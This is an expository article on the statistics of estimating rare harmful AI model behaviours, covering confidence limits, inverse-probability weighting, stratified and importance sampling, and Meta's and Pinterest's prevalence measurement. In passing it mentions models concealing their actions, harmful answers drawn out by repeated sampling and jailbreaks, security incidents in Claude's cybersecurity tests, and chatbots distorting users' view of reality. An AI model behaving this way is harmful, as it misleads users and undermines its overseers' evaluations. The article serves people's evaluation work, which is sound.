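# Building trustworthy evaluation sets for rare catastrophic model behaviours

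## What a rate of one in ten thousand demands of a sample

An evaluation set is a collection of prompts or recorded conversations, each labelled for whether an AI model behaved in a particular way. Developers use these sets to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and to monitor it afterwards. A few hundred or a few thousand items are enough for common behaviours. But if a model gives real help with a weapon, or conceals what it has done, in only one interaction in ten thousand, a set of that size will usually contain no example of the behaviour.

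Rates that low still matter because chatbots have so many conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, looked for three ways a chatbot can disempower its users. Severe cases of each occurred at rates between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. One of the three is distorting the user's picture of reality. At the study's estimated rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for such distortion.

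### Population, sample and error

Measuring such a rate is mostly a problem of survey statistics. The population is all the units an estimate describes, and a unit is whatever one counts, such as a conversation. The rate, which internet platforms call prevalence, is the share of those units that show the behaviour. A sample is the part of the population that someone examines, and a label is the verdict on one sampled unit.

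The population needs a precise definition, as Montaquila and Kalton insist in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, because an estimate holds only for the units that could have entered the sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's ChatGPT misbehaves. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and every conversation with an attached file, and note that their rates best describe the remaining conversations. A behaviour that users provoke mainly by attaching files would barely show up in those rates, however common it was.

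In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has held 10 million conversations and did something dangerous in 1,000 of them. The true rate is therefore 1 in 10,000, but the developer does not know this. The developer can pay for 5,000 human labels. We assume for now that the labellers make no mistakes, though in practice wrong labels can outnumber the dangerous conversations when the rate is this low.

Suppose the developer could repeatedly draw samples of 5,000 conversations and compute an estimate from each. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true rate. An unbiased estimator is right on average, though any single estimate may be far off. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the relative standard error is the standard error divided by the true rate. The relative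 standard error is more informative for rare events, because a standard error of 1 in 10,000 is trivial when the true rate is 10% but as large as the rate itself when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

### Finding a behaviour and counting it

People test models with two different aims, and data that serve one can be useless for the other. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour by any means they can think of. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use as an "existence proof", because one example is enough to show that the behaviour can happen. Testers should look wherever failures seem likely, and it does not matter how they chose where to look.

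Estimating how often the behaviour happens requires a known inclusion probability for each unit, meaning the chance, fixed by the sampling design, that the unit enters the sample. Units in a set of hard cases have no such probability. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test of a model on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad answers. The model complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of them. The remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often users get a bad answer, as OpenAI warns. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a percentage from red-teaming can be a proper estimate, but only after the testers have defined the distribution of attack goals it is supposed to describe.

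A test can also understate the failure rate in use. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test result places no limit on that rate. If a model fails only on inputs that users enter constantly but the test almost never draws, it can pass the test and still fail often in use. Ruling this out requires an assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones, which adding test items cannot supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that in practice red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or money, so finding no risk does not show that the risk is low.

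A search can find rare incidents without showing how often they occur. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude might have had internet access, and it reported three security incidents. In August it found that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Dividing three by 141,000 would not have given the incident rate, because nobody knew what share of the incidents the search had caught.

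Developers also still need people to search for very rare failures, because estimating rates from a sample can easily miss them. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million (the chance is a little under one in ten).

### What 5,000 random labels can show

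The simplest way to get known inclusion probabilities is to draw a simple random sample, in which every possible set of 5,000 conversations has the same chance of selection. Each conversation's inclusion probability is 5,000 divided by 10 million, or 1 in 2,000. If the population has 1,000 dangerous conversations, the sample contains 0.5 of them on average.

One random draw misses the dangerous conversations with probability 0.9999, so 5,000 draws all miss with probability 0.9999^5000, which is close to e^(−0.5), or 61%. About 30% of samples contain one dangerous conversation and 9% contain two or more. The estimated rate is therefore 0, 2 in 10,000, 4 in 10,000, and so on. The estimator is unbiased because these estimates average 1 in 10,000, but every one of them is off by at least 1 in 10,000, which is as large as the true rate. The relative standard error is 141%.

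A clean sample does support an upper limit on the rate. The 95% limit is the rate p at which a sample of n conversations would have only a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is nearly −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. For 5,000 clean labels the limit is 6 in 10,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6,000 of the 10 million conversations were dangerous, which is six times the real number.

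The rule is the zero-case version of the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits, which work for any count. The upper limit is the value of p above which a count as low as the observed one becomes improbable, and the lower limit is the value below which a count as high becomes improbable. One case in 5,000 gives a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 11 in 10,000. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard two-sided interval leaves 2.5% for each end, but with no cases the lower limit is zero and its 2.5% is unused. The upper limit that statistical software prints is then really a 97.5% limit, which for no cases in 5,000 is 7.4 in 10,000.

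All of this requires the sample size, n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' published results, notes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not even establish that the count was zero.

An upper limit is also weak evidence that a model has improved. A sample of 5,000 comes back clean 61% of the time at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 78% of the time at half that rate, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two. Kaur calculates that it would take about 46,000 clean labels to shift the odds between those rates by a factor of ten.

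To estimate the rate with any precision, the developer needs cases. When cases are rare, the variance of their number is about equal to its average, so a sample that expects k cases has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For an interval of plus or minus 20%, 1.96/√k must equal 0.2, which gives k = 96. At one case per 10,000 labels, that is about 960,000 labels, or 192 times the budget. (The sample would then be nearly a tenth of the population, and drawing without repeats would trim the number to about 876,000.)

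| Random labels | Expected cases | Chance of no cases | 95% upper limit if there are none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 6 in 10,000 | 141% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.3 in 10,000 | 32% |
| 960,000 | 96 | practically zero | 0.03 in 10,000 | 10% |

### Weights that undo an uneven sample

Almost all of those 960,000 labels would go to harmless conversations. Sampling suspicious-looking conversations more heavily would reduce the number of labels needed, but the unweighted rate in that sample would exaggerate the true rate. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard correction. Each sampled conversation gets a weight of one divided by its probability of being included in the sample. The sum of the weights of the dangerous conversations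 estimates how many there are in the population, and dividing that sum by the population size gives the estimated rate. In the simple random sample above, every weight is 2,000, so each dangerous conversation found counts as 2,000 in the estimate.

In this example, there are four conversations, A to D, of which A and C are dangerous. The developer can label only one and picks it at random, with the unequal chances shown in the table.

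| Conversation | Inclusion probability | Weight | Dangerous? | Estimated total if drawn | Probability × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 8 | yes | 8 | 1 |
| D | 1/8 | 8 | no | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2, the true number of dangerous conversations. Without weights, the draw would pick a dangerous conversation 5/8 of the time, although only two of the four are dangerous.

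The example works for any numbers. A dangerous unit with inclusion probability π adds 1/π to the estimate when it enters the sample and nothing otherwise, so it adds π × 1/π = 1 on average, and the average estimate equals the true count. As Montaquila and Kalton put it, the labels are fixed and only the weights are random, so the proof does not depend on a theory of where dangerous conversations come from. It requires only that every π be above zero. If C had no chance of selection, the average would be 1 instead of 2, and a bigger sample of the same design would not correct the error.

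An unbiased estimate can still vary widely from sample to sample. In the example the standard error is 2.4, worse than the 2.0 that equal chances would give, because C is dangerous and had only one chance in eight of being drawn. If A and B were the dangerous pair, the same design would still be unbiased, and its standard error would be 1.4. Uneven sampling reduces the error when the real cases have the high probabilities, but can greatly increase it when a case turns up among units that looked safe. Stratified sampling, which samples each group of units at its own rate, and importance sampling, which draws from a deliberately altered distribution, both depend on this weight.

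### Rare inputs and rare answers

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise in two ways. One prompt in 10,000 might make the model fail every time while the others never do. Or every prompt might make it fail once in 10,000 answers, since a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. With one answer per prompt, the two cases are indistinguishable. With ten, the share of prompts with at least one failure stays at 1 in 10,000 in the first case but rises to about 10 in 10,000 in the second.

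The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies the case where rarity comes only from the inputs. It takes a model M that always returns its most probable output, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that returns 1 for the behaviour in question, and estimates the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. The behaviours in the experiments had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The experiments allowed about 60,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

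Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked at the other kind by putting 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful one. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Real models show a mixture of the two kinds. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports results from three answers per prompt from several models. In that study, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure, while several prompts failed all three times. Three answers are far too few to expose a prompt that fails once in a thousand.

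The 74% is correct, but it measures a different quantity from the 1.6%. If one answer fails with probability p, at least one of K answers fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison of two jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) had effectively given one method 392 answers per request and the other only one, and on that basis had rated the first more effective. The failure rate in deployment is the chance that a single answer fails, averaged over the inputs users really send. The chance of at least one failure in K answers is relevant to an attacker who can keep asking.

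### What counts as one

The choice of unit, such as users or messages, can change a rate by a factor of ten or more even if the model stays the same. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. A person who sends fifty messages in a week counts as a case if one of them qualifies, but the other forty-nine lower the rate per message. OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, also reflect different definitions, since the one for messages included implicit signs.

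Suppose each conversation in the invented population contains ten messages from the model, and each dangerous conversation contains one dangerous message. The rate per message is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a million people held the 10 million conversations. The rate per user is 1 in 1,000 if the dangerous conversations involved 1,000 different people, and 1 in 100,000 if they involved only ten. Agent sessions, in which a model carries out a task through a long series of actions such as running commands, widen the range further. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, about 2% of 200-action sessions will include a dangerous action.

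Problems arise when a rate's numerator and denominator use different units. Kaur found a case in Anthropic's published documentation for its older model Claude 2. Evaluators gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each, for a total of 1,640 answers. According to the document, four prompts drew a harmful response, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but the rate per answer can't be calculated because the document does not include the number of harmful answers.

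Several answers to one prompt, or several messages from one user, also tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With groups of m units and a correlation ρ inside each group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the developer's 5,000 labels would be equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones. Red-teaming by a skilled person is the extreme case, because the reply to each probe shapes the next. Kaur counts a hundred such probes from one expert as a single trial.

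## Stratified sampling in Meta's count of harmful views

Social networks had to measure rates this low before AI developers did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly publishes estimates of how often people see posts that break its rules on nudity, violence, terrorism and other matters. *Prevalence*, Meta's account of its method, defines the rate as the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all views. A view normally means that a post appeared on someone's screen. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views instead of posts because content does harm when people see it, and a few posts reach huge audiences while others reach nobody.

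To estimate the rate, Meta samples views and has reviewers decide whether the post behind each one breaks the rules. They look at the entire post, even if the user saw only part of it. Meta wrote in its May 2022 *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* that at least two people reviewed every sampled post and a third settled any disagreement. Meta now says only that it "may have two people review a sample".

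The sample covers the parts of the two apps that account for more than 90% of views, though Meta does not sample every one of those parts for every kind of violation. It excludes private messages on Messenger and Instagram Direct. These omissions could make the published rate too low. If the rate were 0.08% in the 90% of views that Meta covered and 0.8% in the other 10%, the overall rate would be 0.15%, nearly double the published one.

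An average over all views can also stay flat while one group gets much more abuse. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) covers a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a jump in threats and abuse against US lawmakers after Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both can be true, because comments aimed at lawmakers are a tiny part of what people view.

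In the second quarter of 2026, the latest for which Meta has published figures, nudity or sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Each range is a 95% confidence interval. To get an interval as narrow as the one for nudity, at a rate of 0.075%, a simple random sample would need at least 290,000 labels, even if the unrounded interval is twice as wide as the published one. In a Facebook paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) put the practical limit at about 1,000 new labels a day for each group of rules, or some 90,000 a quarter. Either Meta now labels far more than that, or it gets more information from each label.

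### Sampling riskier places more heavily

Meta uses stratified sampling for some kinds of violation. This method samples each group of units at its own rate, which is one way to get more information from each label. In Meta's example, if people saw more violations in Groups, Facebook's discussion communities, than in Feed, the main stream of posts, Meta would sample views in Groups more heavily.

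The stratified estimator puts the groups back together in their true proportions:

Estimated rate = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …

Here W is a group's share of the population and p̂ is the share of violations among its labels. The estimate again uses Horvitz and Thompson's inverse-probability weighting, so if n of a group's N units get labels, each label has a weight of N/n. The samples from different groups are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over the groups, where p is the group's true rate.

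The formula also shows how to split a fixed number of labels between groups. One more label in a group reduces the variance by about W² × p(1 − p)/n². The best split makes this reduction equal across groups, because otherwise moving a label to the group with the larger reduction would improve the estimate. The reductions are equal when n is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), the group's size times its standard deviation. This is the allocation rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman set out in 1934. For rare behaviours √(p(1 − p)) is nearly √p, so a group with 100 times the risk should be sampled at only ten times the rate.

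Suppose the developer with 10 million conversations has an automatic filter that flags 1% of them, and the 100,000 flagged conversations include 800 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. The rate is then 80 in 10,000 in the flagged group and about 0.2 in 10,000 in the rest. The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, which is about 8,900 for the flagged group and 44,500 for the unflagged one. Of 5,000 labels, about 834 therefore go to flagged conversations and 4,166 to unflagged ones. This makes a flagged conversation about 20 times as likely to be labelled as an unflagged one, although it is about 400 times as likely to be dangerous.

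With this design the developer can expect to find 6.8 dangerous conversations, compared with 0.5 in a simple random sample. But the relative standard error falls only from about 141% to 76%. Reducing it to 10% would still take roughly 270,000 labels.

YouTube had a similar experience when it used classifier scores to choose which videos to review (Liu, 2019, *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*). The sample contained more than three times as many violating videos, but the confidence interval narrowed by only a little over 30%.

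### The cases the filter misses

Most of the remaining error comes from the 200 dangerous conversations that the filter did not flag. The labelled sample of 4,166 unflagged conversations contains 0.08 of them on average, so about 92% of samples contain none. Each one that is sampled adds 9,900,000/4,166, or about 2,376, cases to the estimated total. The estimate is therefore usually around 800 and occasionally above 3,000. It averages 1,000 because the estimator is unbiased, but about 71% of estimates are too low.

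The margin of error is also too small in the same samples. If the labelled items from the unflagged group include no cases, the usual formula gives the same standard error as if the whole group were harmless. That figure is typically about 310 cases, while the real standard error is 755. Nominal 95% intervals built from the calculated standard error contain the true total in only about 81% of samples.

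Liu found the same fault in simulations. In a small example with 1,000 labels, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group produced no positives. In a more realistic simulation with five groups, intervals of this kind performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 labels. Liu preferred the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary observations to each group before calculating the limits.

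When the unflagged sample contains no hits, the filter also looks perfect. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose that platforms report recall, the share of true violations that their systems catch, to meet an EU requirement for indicators of accuracy. They show in simulations that estimating recall takes much less work with stratified sampling using classifiers. At very low violation rates, though, the estimate can be almost meaningless. The filter in our example has a recall of 80%, but the developer would estimate it at 100% in 92% of samples, and a single unflagged hit would lower the estimate to about 25%.

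If the developer spent all 5,000 labels on flagged conversations, it could not tell how large the estimate's error was, because the labels would look the same whether the filter missed 200 cases or 20,000. If it missed 200, the estimate would average 800 with a standard error of about 125, and its typical distance from the truth, counting both bias and variance, would be about 24% of the true total, far better than 76%.

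A better filter makes the estimate much more precise. If the 100,000 flagged conversations contained 990 of the 1,000 cases, the best split would be to label about 2,494 flagged and 2,506 unflagged conversations, and the relative standard error would be 28%.

| Design with 5,000 labels | Expected cases found | Relative standard error | Random labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
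| Simple random sample | 0.5 | 141% | 5,000 |
| Filter that holds 800 of the 1,000 cases | 6.8 | 76% | 17,500 |
| Filter that holds 990 of the 1,000 cases | 24.7 | 28% | 127,000 |

The sample can't show which of the two filters the developer has, because the unflagged labels would all be clean more than 99% of the time with the better filter and 92% of the time with the worse one. By the rule of three, 2,506 clean labels show only that the unflagged group has fewer than about 11,800 dangerous conversations. With 4,166 clean labels the limit is 7,100, and 5,000 clean labels from a simple random sample would have put the limit for the whole population at 6,000. The design with the smallest standard error therefore gives the weakest guarantee about what the filter misses, and a claim of 28% precision depends on separate evidence about the filter.

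The allocation has a similar weakness, because Neyman's rule depends on the rate in each group, which the developer doesn't know and has to guess, often from earlier samples. Liu warns that a group with no past cases can get an estimated rate of zero, and would then get no labels at all under the rule. This is more likely when the groups are very fine. Liu cites textbook advice to use no more than six or seven groups, and suggests merging those in which nobody has found a case.

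### Publishing only an upper limit

For its rarest violations, Meta publishes an upper limit instead of an estimate. It reported that terrorist propaganda made up at most 0.05% of views on Facebook and 0.06% on Instagram in the last quarter of 2021. About 6,000 randomly sampled views with no violations found would be enough to support a limit of 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000. Meta cautions that such limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. A violation that makes up 1 in 10,000 views could therefore double or disappear without detectably changing the published figure.

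Torabi and colleagues proposed a way to calculate these limits when the labels contain few violations or none. They were aiming at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their method, the Bucketed-Beta-Binomial, starts from a classifier that gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and divides the scores into K equal ranges, or buckets, usually between five and ten. It then works as follows:

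1. Before any labels arrive, the method assumes that the violation rate in each bucket follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. It sets a = b = 1/K. This has the same effect as having already seen 1/K of a violating item and 1/K of a harmless one in each bucket.
2. If reviewers then find n⁺ violating and n⁻ harmless items in a bucket, the distribution becomes Beta(a + n⁺, b + n⁻). Its mean is (a + n⁺)/(a + b + n⁺ + n⁻), which is above zero even when n⁺ is zero.
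3. The buckets' means, weighted by the share of all items in each bucket, add up to an estimate of the overall rate. The variances add up in the same way with squared weights.
4. The upper limit is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. The true rate should exceed it 2.5% of the time.

When a large group has no observed cases, the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary items, as the invented population shows. One typical sample from the first filter has seven cases among the 834 flagged labels and none among the 4,166 unflagged ones. The ordinary calculation estimates 839 cases, with an upper limit of about 1,460. If we treat the two groups as two buckets, so that a = b = 1/2, the method of Torabi and colleagues estimates about 2,090 cases, with an upper limit of about 5,400. More than half of that estimate comes from the imaginary half-case in the unflagged group. With a = b = 1/5,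 the value for five buckets, the same labels would give an upper limit of about 3,500.

Torabi and colleagues compared their method with bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws samples from the labelled items to see how much the estimate varies. If the labels contain no violations, neither do the redrawn samples, so bootstrapping can put the limit at zero. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations, using real distributions of scores for two groups of rules and generating labels from curves that experts had fitted to past data. At a true rate of 3 in 10,000, the new method's limits were too low about 2.5% of the time, as intended, once the sample exceeded 20,000 labels. Bootstrapped limits were too low more often. With smaller samples the new method tended to overestimate, which the researchers considered the safer error. At a true rate of 26 in 10,000, the new method needed 50,000 labels and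 bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

These tests are encouraging, but even the lower rate was three times the top of the range the method was designed for. With 30,000 labels, the average interval was 4 in 10,000 wide, which is wider than the rate itself. The equal-width buckets are another weak point. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) reports that they can be unreliable for rare violations because most items fall into the lowest bucket, leaving too few labels in the others. The system it describes merges neighbouring buckets until each has a minimum number of labels and of positives.

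### Views and conversations that come in groups

A viral post does not in itself make a random sample of views less precise, as long as each view is drawn separately. Precision falls when a design draws units in groups, for instance by picking 500 users and labelling ten conversations from each. The design effect measures this loss as the variance of the estimate under the design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The earlier factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ for correlated groups is a design effect.

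Suppose each of the million users in the invented population had ten conversations. If 1,000 different users had one dangerous conversation each, ρ would be about zero and the design effect about 1. But if 100 users accounted for all 1,000, all ten of each user's conversations would be dangerous. Then ρ would be 1 and the design effect 10, because once one of a user's conversations was labelled, the other nine labels would add no information.

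Stratification lowers the design effect. With the first filter it is 0.29, because 5,000 labels give the same precision as 17,500 from a simple random sample. If the developer also drew the conversations in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group in both the flagged and unflagged parts, the variance would again grow by a factor of 1.9, and the relative standard error would rise from 76% to 104%.

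Popular content can also bias the estimate. YouTube can sample videos in proportion to their views, and a few videos account for a large share of all views. Liu points out that the estimator assumes a video can be sampled more than once. Drawing each video only once would give the most popular ones too little weight.

### What the auditors checked

In 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. It concluded that Meta had suitable internal controls and had calculated the published metrics correctly in all material respects. Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022) lists the controls, which include computing the metrics at least twice, using separate programs, and investigating any difference above 0.1%.

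EY's opinion explicitly excludes how Meta identified and labelled violating content, as well as Meta's written description of its sampling method. An earlier outside review, by a panel of experts that Facebook set up, looked at the method itself. The panel found prevalence a reasonable measure and asked for more detail, such as rates for particular parts of the world (Plumb, 2019, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*). Neither review rules out a rate that is wrong because labellers misjudged the posts, and when the rate is low, even a small change in how they judge can have a large effect on it.

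In the second quarter of 2025, for example, the rate of nudity and sexual activity that Meta measured on Instagram rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this to better measurement and denies any real increase in views. In the third quarter, the rates of nudity and sexual activity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and the rate of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes these increases largely to changes in reviewer training and the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. In the fourth quarter, Instagram's rate for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation.

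A 95% interval covers the uncertainty from sampling views, but not the effect of a change in how they are labelled. So although the last two intervals don't overlap, the apparent rise of about half doesn't establish that exposure went up, and Meta may well be right that little had changed for users. Social Media Today observed of the third-quarter figures that the change in labelling makes it hard to tell whether the rise means anything. Having reviewers label one set of views under both the old and new procedures would separate the effect of the labelling change from any real change in exposure, and publishing the comparison would let outsiders check Meta's explanation.

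In March 2026 Meta announced what may be a larger change. It was using AI tools to help measure prevalence, and its next reports would reflect this. In the following report, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement, but the report's overview does not mention whether AI tools also labelled the sample. If similar models do both jobs, they may overlook the same posts, which would then stay on the platform and be missing from the count. A switch from human to AI labels could therefore lower the measured rate even if people saw just as much violating content.

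## Sampling by risk score in Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest already uses language models to label the samples behind its prevalence figures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year across several kinds of violation. Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, whereas Meta divides views into groups. That chance depends on the item's view count and a screening score, an automatic estimate of risk that takes little compute. This method, called importance sampling, draws more often where violations are likely, then weights each draw to correct for the uneven selection.

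Pinterest samples Pins (posts, usually an image or video), but the rate is again a share of views. If a Pin had C views in a day, and Y is 1 when it breaks the rules and 0 when it does not, the rate is

θ = ΣCY / ΣC

where both sums run over every Pin that anyone saw that day. User reports are a poor substitute. The measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports, partly because people do not report content they were looking for.

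### How a Pin gets into the sample

Each Pin gets a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here s is the screening score, the powers ν and γ control how strongly views and score affect a Pin's weight, and ε is a small floor. A Pin's chance on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and these chances together form the proposal distribution. If both powers are zero, every Pin has the same chance. If ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance is proportional to views. Pinterest sets both powers to 1. A Pin too new to have a score can get the day's median score.

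The population can contain tens of millions of Pins, so Pinterest draws the sample in a single pass. For each Pin, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w, where w is the Pin's weight. It keeps the m Pins with the smallest results, where m is the number of labels Pinterest can afford. The result averages 1/w, so Pins with larger weights are more likely to be selected. This method, called weighted reservoir sampling, never needs to hold more than m Pins in memory.

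The method cannot select a Pin twice, so a Pin's chance of being sampled is not exactly proportional to its weight. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) gives an example in which two items are sampled from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. Proportional chances would be 40% for each light item and 80% for the heavy one, but the actual chances are 43% and 70%. The difference is negligible when the sample is a tiny part of the population and no Pin has a dominant weight. For other cases, Pinterest stores τ, the largest result among the sampled Pins, from which it can approximate the inclusion probability of a Pin with weight w as 1 − e^(−wτ).

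### From a weighted sample to a rate

The estimator Hansen and Hurwitz published in 1943 is simplest for draws with replacement, where the same Pin can be drawn more than once. It divides each drawn value by the chance of that draw and averages the results. Like Horvitz and Thompson's estimator, it is unbiased if every unit has a chance above zero of being drawn, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes. In the following example, four Pins have 10,000 views in total, only Pin C breaks the rules, and the true rate is 5%.

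| Pin | Views | Score plus floor | Weight | Chance per draw | Breaks the rules? | Views ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.1 | no | 50,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.2 | no | 20,000 |
| C | 500 | 0.80 | 400 | 0.4 | yes | 1,250 |
| D | 500 | 0.60 | 300 | 0.3 | no | 1,667 |

A single draw has a 40% chance of selecting C, which gives an estimate of 1,250 violating views. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.4 × 1,250 = 500, which is correct.

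Pinterest's main formula divides the estimated number of violating views by the total number of views estimated from the same draws. If two draws pick C and B, the estimate is (1,250 + 0)/(1,250 + 20,000), or 5.9%. If they pick C and A, it is 1,250/51,250, or 2.4%. Both samples contain the same evidence of violations, and the estimates differ only because A adds 50,000 to the denominator while B adds 20,000. Dividing the average of the two draws' violating-view estimates, 625, by the known total of 10,000 views would give 6.25% both times. A ratio of two estimates is also slightly biased in small samples, though the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

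Pinterest calculates a 95% interval by first computing (CY − θ̂C)/p for each draw, where θ̂ is the estimated rate. The variance of θ̂ is the variance of these values divided by m and by the square of the estimated total views. The interval is too narrow if the sample happens to contain no violation with a large weight, as is also true of stratified samples.

### The best power of the score

Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, looked for the selection chances that minimise variance at a fixed cost. Liu derives the answer for rare violations on YouTube. Let v be an item's share of all views and q its chance on each draw. If the total number of views is known, m draws give an estimate with variance

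(1/m) × (ΣYv²/q − θ²).

Nobody knows Y before labelling, so Liu replaces it with g, the share of violations among views with the same score. The goal is then to minimise Σgv²/q while keeping the sum of all q equal to one. A small increase in one item's q reduces Σgv²/q by gv²/q² per unit of added probability. As with Neyman's allocation, the total is smallest when this reduction is the same for every item. So q² is proportional to gv², and q is proportional to v√g, an item's views times the square root of its risk.

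Pinterest's γ = 1 would follow this rule if its score were proportional to the square root of the risk. If the score is calibrated, meaning that it equals the risk, γ = 1 is surprisingly bad. Drawing in proportion to v × g^γ turns the sum into

(Σvg^γ) × (Σvg^(1−γ)).

The variance is the same at γ and 1 − γ, so γ = 1 gives the same variance as γ = 0, which ignores the score. The variance is lowest at γ = ½.

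The invented population shows this in numbers. The filter that flagged 800 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations acts as a calibrated score with two values, 80 in 10,000 for flagged conversations and about 0.2 in 10,000 for the rest. With 5,000 draws, the results are:

| Power γ | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Expected cases found | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 141% |
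| ½ | 837 | 4,163 | 6.8 | 76% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 141% |
| 2 | 4,997 | 3 | 40 | about 2,500% |

With γ = 1, the developer finds 64 times as many cases as with simple random sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. About 98% of samples contain none of the unflagged cases, and their estimates cluster around 800. In the other 2%, a single unflagged case adds 9,900 to the estimated total.

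Finding more cases is poor evidence of a better estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that sampling by risk score made the share of violations in production samples 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in three policy areas, and conclude that fewer labels can reach a given interval width. The higher share alone doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may be true.

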